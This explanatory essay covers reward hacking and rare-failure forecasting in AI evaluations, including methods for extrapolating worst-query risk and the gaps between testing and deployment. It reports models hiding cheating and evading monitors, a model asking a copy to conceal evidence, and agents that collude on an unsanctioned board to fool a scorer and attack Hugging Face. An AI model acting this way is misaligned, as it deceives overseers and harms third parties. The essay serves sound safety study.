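In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) decline to infer a general effect of scale from differences in reward hacking between models, because models of different sizes also differ in training, architecture, prompts and tasks. They want researchers to report the number of independent runs, what the model could see of the tests, their criteria for an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. When Thaman closed the shortcuts, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent.

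That caution applies to any claim that stronger models cheat more or less. It applies less to claims about inability, because the skill needed to use a particular loophole stays the same while models improve. The Firefox comparison showed this for exploits much harder than a readable index. If a developer trusts a grader because models from two years ago never fooled it, that record becomes weaker evidence with each new model release, even if the grader doesn't change. A stronger model might still be unable to use the exploit, but the developer would need new tests to know.

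Disinclination doesn't weaken in the same way, and it can grow stronger. The DeepSeek pair suggests that training can greatly change how often a model exploits without changing its skill much, and the exploit rate of Anthropic's models fell from 3.9 per cent to zero while they became more capable. But the next version of a model may not share the current one's reluctance. That reluctance can also fail within a single version when a task gets harder to solve honestly, as it did for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A developer who relies on it would have to measure it again with each new model, on tasks as hard as the ones the model will get.

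A more capable model that is looking for flaws covers more ground per attempt, so if it finds none, insufficient search is a less likely explanation. But a more capable model that is only working on the task may solve it directly and never open the folder that contains the flaw. It may then examine the grader less than a weaker model that gets stuck and starts looking around.

Greater capability can also make a clean record harder to trust, because a model may get better at hiding an exploit. AISI reads the transcripts of its published capability tests by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, it has caught all the cheating in those results. It warns that more capable models could cheat in unforeseen ways or do more to conceal it. OpenAI found that Astra could evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, but mostly in tests where it was told to.

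METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR also said that a standard pre-release test can't show whether a later model behaves better or is just better at evading the monitors, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

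## Rare behaviour across many uses

A model that almost never uses an exploit can pass every test and still use it regularly after release, because people use a released model far more often than anyone tests it. Suppose a model forges a results file in one of every ten million uses on average. If the uses are independent, the chance of seeing at least one forgery in 10,000 tests is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.001

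or 0.1 per cent. In a billion uses, the same model would forge the file about 100 times. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30 million clean tests to show that the rate is below one in ten million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that events nobody saw during development will probably become prominent in deployment.

By contrast, if a model is truly unable to forge the results file, because it has no permission to write to it and no way round that restriction, its chance of forging the file is zero, and a billion uses produce no forgeries. This holds only while the model and its tools stay the same, since a user might run the model with administrator rights. A clumsy model that always tries to forge the file and succeeds by luck once in ten million uses is not truly unable in this sense.

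The risk may also be concentrated in a few prompts. If one prompt in ten million leads to forgery every time, anyone who finds it can forge results whenever they like.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast behaviour too rare to appear in tests. They measured how close the model came to the behaviour on each test query, then used the queries where it came closest to estimate what would happen with many more queries.

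A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. If a model chooses a power-seeking answer in two of every 1,000 responses to a particular query, the elicitation probability is 0.2 per cent. A single response would almost certainly not show the behaviour.

The highest elicitation probability among n queries should be close to the value that one query in n exceeds. A developer with 1,000 test queries can estimate that value for n = 100 and n = 1,000, but has to extrapolate for n = 100,000.

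To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For many kinds of data, extreme value theory predicts that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

In practice, if p is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion. In the invented example below, the exponent shrinks by a third each time.

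| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−3, or 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10^−2, or 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−1.33, or 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−0.89, or 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−0.59, or 26% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues call the highest value among n queries the worst-query risk. They also forecast the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50 per cent. Their third measure, aggregate risk, is the chance that the behaviour appears at least once if the model answers each query once:

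aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one query does not produce the behaviour, and their product is the chance that none does. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the aggregate risk is 63 per cent, even though no single query looks dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their first tests, on attempts to misuse Claude models, Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The mean error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the results instead of a line to the top ten, had a mean error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

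Their method's forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time, so the other 28 per cent missed by more than that. It underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

They then tested misaligned actions in ordinary use. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job. The prompts covered fields such as sales and medicine and a range of personalities. With these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions, each offering one misaligned action and one acceptable one. Some of the misaligned actions would have increased the model's power, and others would have kept it running or copied its weights elsewhere.

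For individual questions, the line's forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The forecast is most useful when no test prompt has pushed that probability above 50 per cent, and in those cases the errors were 14 points for the line and 18 for the baseline. In forecasting how many system prompts would push the model above 50 per cent, the line had a mean error of 1.05 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.1 for the baseline.

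These results combine all three kinds of action, so they don't show how well the method forecasts power-seeking alone. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

Forging a results file would be harder to forecast. A developer can read the probability of a multiple-choice answer from the model's output probabilities, but a forgery takes several steps, so the developer would have to run each task many times. If a task leads to forgery in one run out of 1,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that 100 runs will include no forgeries. Jones and colleagues got accurate forecasts from repeated sampling in a smaller misuse test, but they needed 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries.

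### Later tests of the forecast

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that forecasts made from 30 per cent of 7,725 queries reliably predicted the risk among the other 70 per cent. This was an easy test of extrapolation, because the second group was less than two and a half times the size of the first.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got much worse results with real user prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

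They trace such errors to several causes. Random variation in the highest test scores usually pushes the forecast up. The true relationship may also curve away from the straight line, which can push the forecast either way. The most serious problem for safety occurs when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt, because the forecast will then be too low.

They built an experiment around that last problem. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 per cent of the prompts had endings optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87 per cent chance of containing none of these prompts, while the 891 deployment prompts usually included at least one. The same could happen with the date grader. If the writable results file is hidden in every test task but one real task in 50,000 mentions it in the prompt, a line fitted to the test tasks is a poor predictor of what the model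 will do in that real task.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error about 60-fold. Their main method blocks changes that would directly raise the model's risk scores. Without that protection, training can make the forecast more accurate by making the model more dangerous. When they trained without it, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent.

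Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate rare probabilities directly in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They search in stages for prompts that produce increasingly extreme behaviour, tracking how unlikely each stage is. If there are six stages and one in ten of the remaining prompts passes each, the final behaviour has a probability of one in a million. Their method triggered excessively long responses in all 12 models they tested and could estimate the probability with as few as 200 evaluations. But it generates its prompts from a mathematical formula, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

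### When testing differs from use

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately broke this assumption by drawing the test prompts only from the mildest kind of password attack, and the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

OpenAI tried to make the two match by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the forecasts with its behaviour after release.

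Most forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it has done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many.

Williams and colleagues found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including how tools behaved, rather than from the conversations themselves. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A model can therefore seem to avoid an exploit, even when the prompts are real, because the test set-up offers less opportunity or reason to use it.

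Models can also often tell that they are in a test. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, which these figures don't show, reluctance measured in traditional tests may not carry over to deployment, whereas a true inability would.

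Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues say that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10 per cent.

### Users who share what works

Jones and colleagues also assume that people don't change their queries in response to what the model does. Suppose one prompt in a million gives a model a 50 per cent chance of forging the results file. A million unrelated prompts would include that prompt about once, so the expected number of forgeries is 0.5. If its writer posts it online and 10,000 others try it, the expected number rises to about 5,000.

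AI agents can share discoveries in the same way, which undermines the assumption that uses are independent. In another invented example, 20,000 agents work separately and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding and using an exploit, so the expected number of uses is two. If the first agent to find it can tell 1,000 others, and 90 per cent use it, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one agent finds it and about 900 more use it. The three-factor formula still works if someone measures its factors after the discovery, but tests on isolated agents would give the wrong values.

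### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit specified flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

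According to the benchmark's developers, 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), who worked on the investigation, says that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task.

The agents thought the scorer would read a record of their actions and reject answers obtained this way. METR understands that OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those answers. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected. An agent that holds back a working exploit because it wrongly expects to be caught is willing to cheat, even though it may look disinclined.

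The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. METR believes the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, and were less interested in stealing answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research on cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

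On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced the discovery and posted it on the board. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined.

Many agents joined just after the discovery appeared on the board, which suggests they weren't acting independently. Similarity alone wouldn't explain the timing, although most were copies of one model in similar situations and might have behaved alike without communicating. Few of these agents made the discovery, but many were willing to use it. If they had been tested in isolation, evaluators could have recorded very few attacks and wrongly attributed this to reluctance.

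Working in a group also changed what each agent was willing to risk. Some agents with little of their computing budget left gave up their chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked, which an agent working alone had no reason to do.

The incident doesn't show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. It happened during a test of hacking ability, and METR studied only agents that had found the board, so nobody knows how many of the others would have joined. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than 1,000 very long transcripts, and it says the agents doing the analysis were often unreliable.

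### When repair outruns discovery

Wide use also helps defenders, because each exploit gives them another chance to notice the loophole and close it. In the run-up to the Hugging Face attack, other agents misusing an internal system generated so much traffic that the system failed on 4 July. OpenAI started a security investigation the next day and replaced the system on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board.

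That repair did not last. OpenAI restarted its experiments on 7 July, and agents had found a new way to communicate by the following afternoon. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, two days after the main attack began. By then most of the agents on the board had already stopped running, for reasons METR could not determine.

A rough calculation shows what defenders need. If each exploit has the same chance of being noticed, then

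exploits before repair ≈ 1 ÷ chance of noticing each one + exploits per day × days to repair

Suppose a model has 100 million uses a day and exploits a loophole once in every ten million uses, which is ten times a day. If defenders notice one exploit in 20 and take a week to close the loophole, they should expect about 20 exploits before they notice and another 70 during the repair. If they notice only one in 1,000, they should expect about 1,000 exploits before they notice, and the loophole stays open for more than three months.

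Sharing makes the speed of repair more important. If the number of exploits starts at ten a day and doubles daily until the repair, a week produces 1,270 exploits, compared with 70 at a constant ten a day. A one-day repair would limit the total to ten. Defenders therefore have to notice the loophole early and close it faster than news of it spreads.

Rare behaviour is hard to notice. Williams and colleagues' audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, but they designed it to detect only kinds that occur in at least about 0.003 per cent of cases. A behaviour that occurred once in 100,000 conversations could escape the audit and still happen 10,000 times in a billion. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, which could warn developers before the first failure. Early warning is most valuable when a single exploit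 could do serious harm, because a repair afterwards would come too late.

Böhme and Falk found that each doubling of the search in fuzzing produces a similar number of discoveries. If the same pattern holds for exploits found with a model, and use of the model stays steady, each doubling of total use takes twice as long as the one before. New exploits then appear more and more slowly, and defenders who work at a constant pace could catch up. If total use doubles every few months, new exploits keep arriving at about the same rate. A more capable model could also find many at once, as Mythos Preview did, and leave maintainers with a long backlog.

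The kind of repair matters too. Blocking one exploit may only divert a model to another, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' patched runs. Retraining a model to be more reluctant to forge results may reduce the rate from one in ten million to one in 100 million, which still means ten forgeries in a billion uses. Moving the results file where the model cannot reach it would stop that forgery however many people used the model, provided the new location had no loophole.
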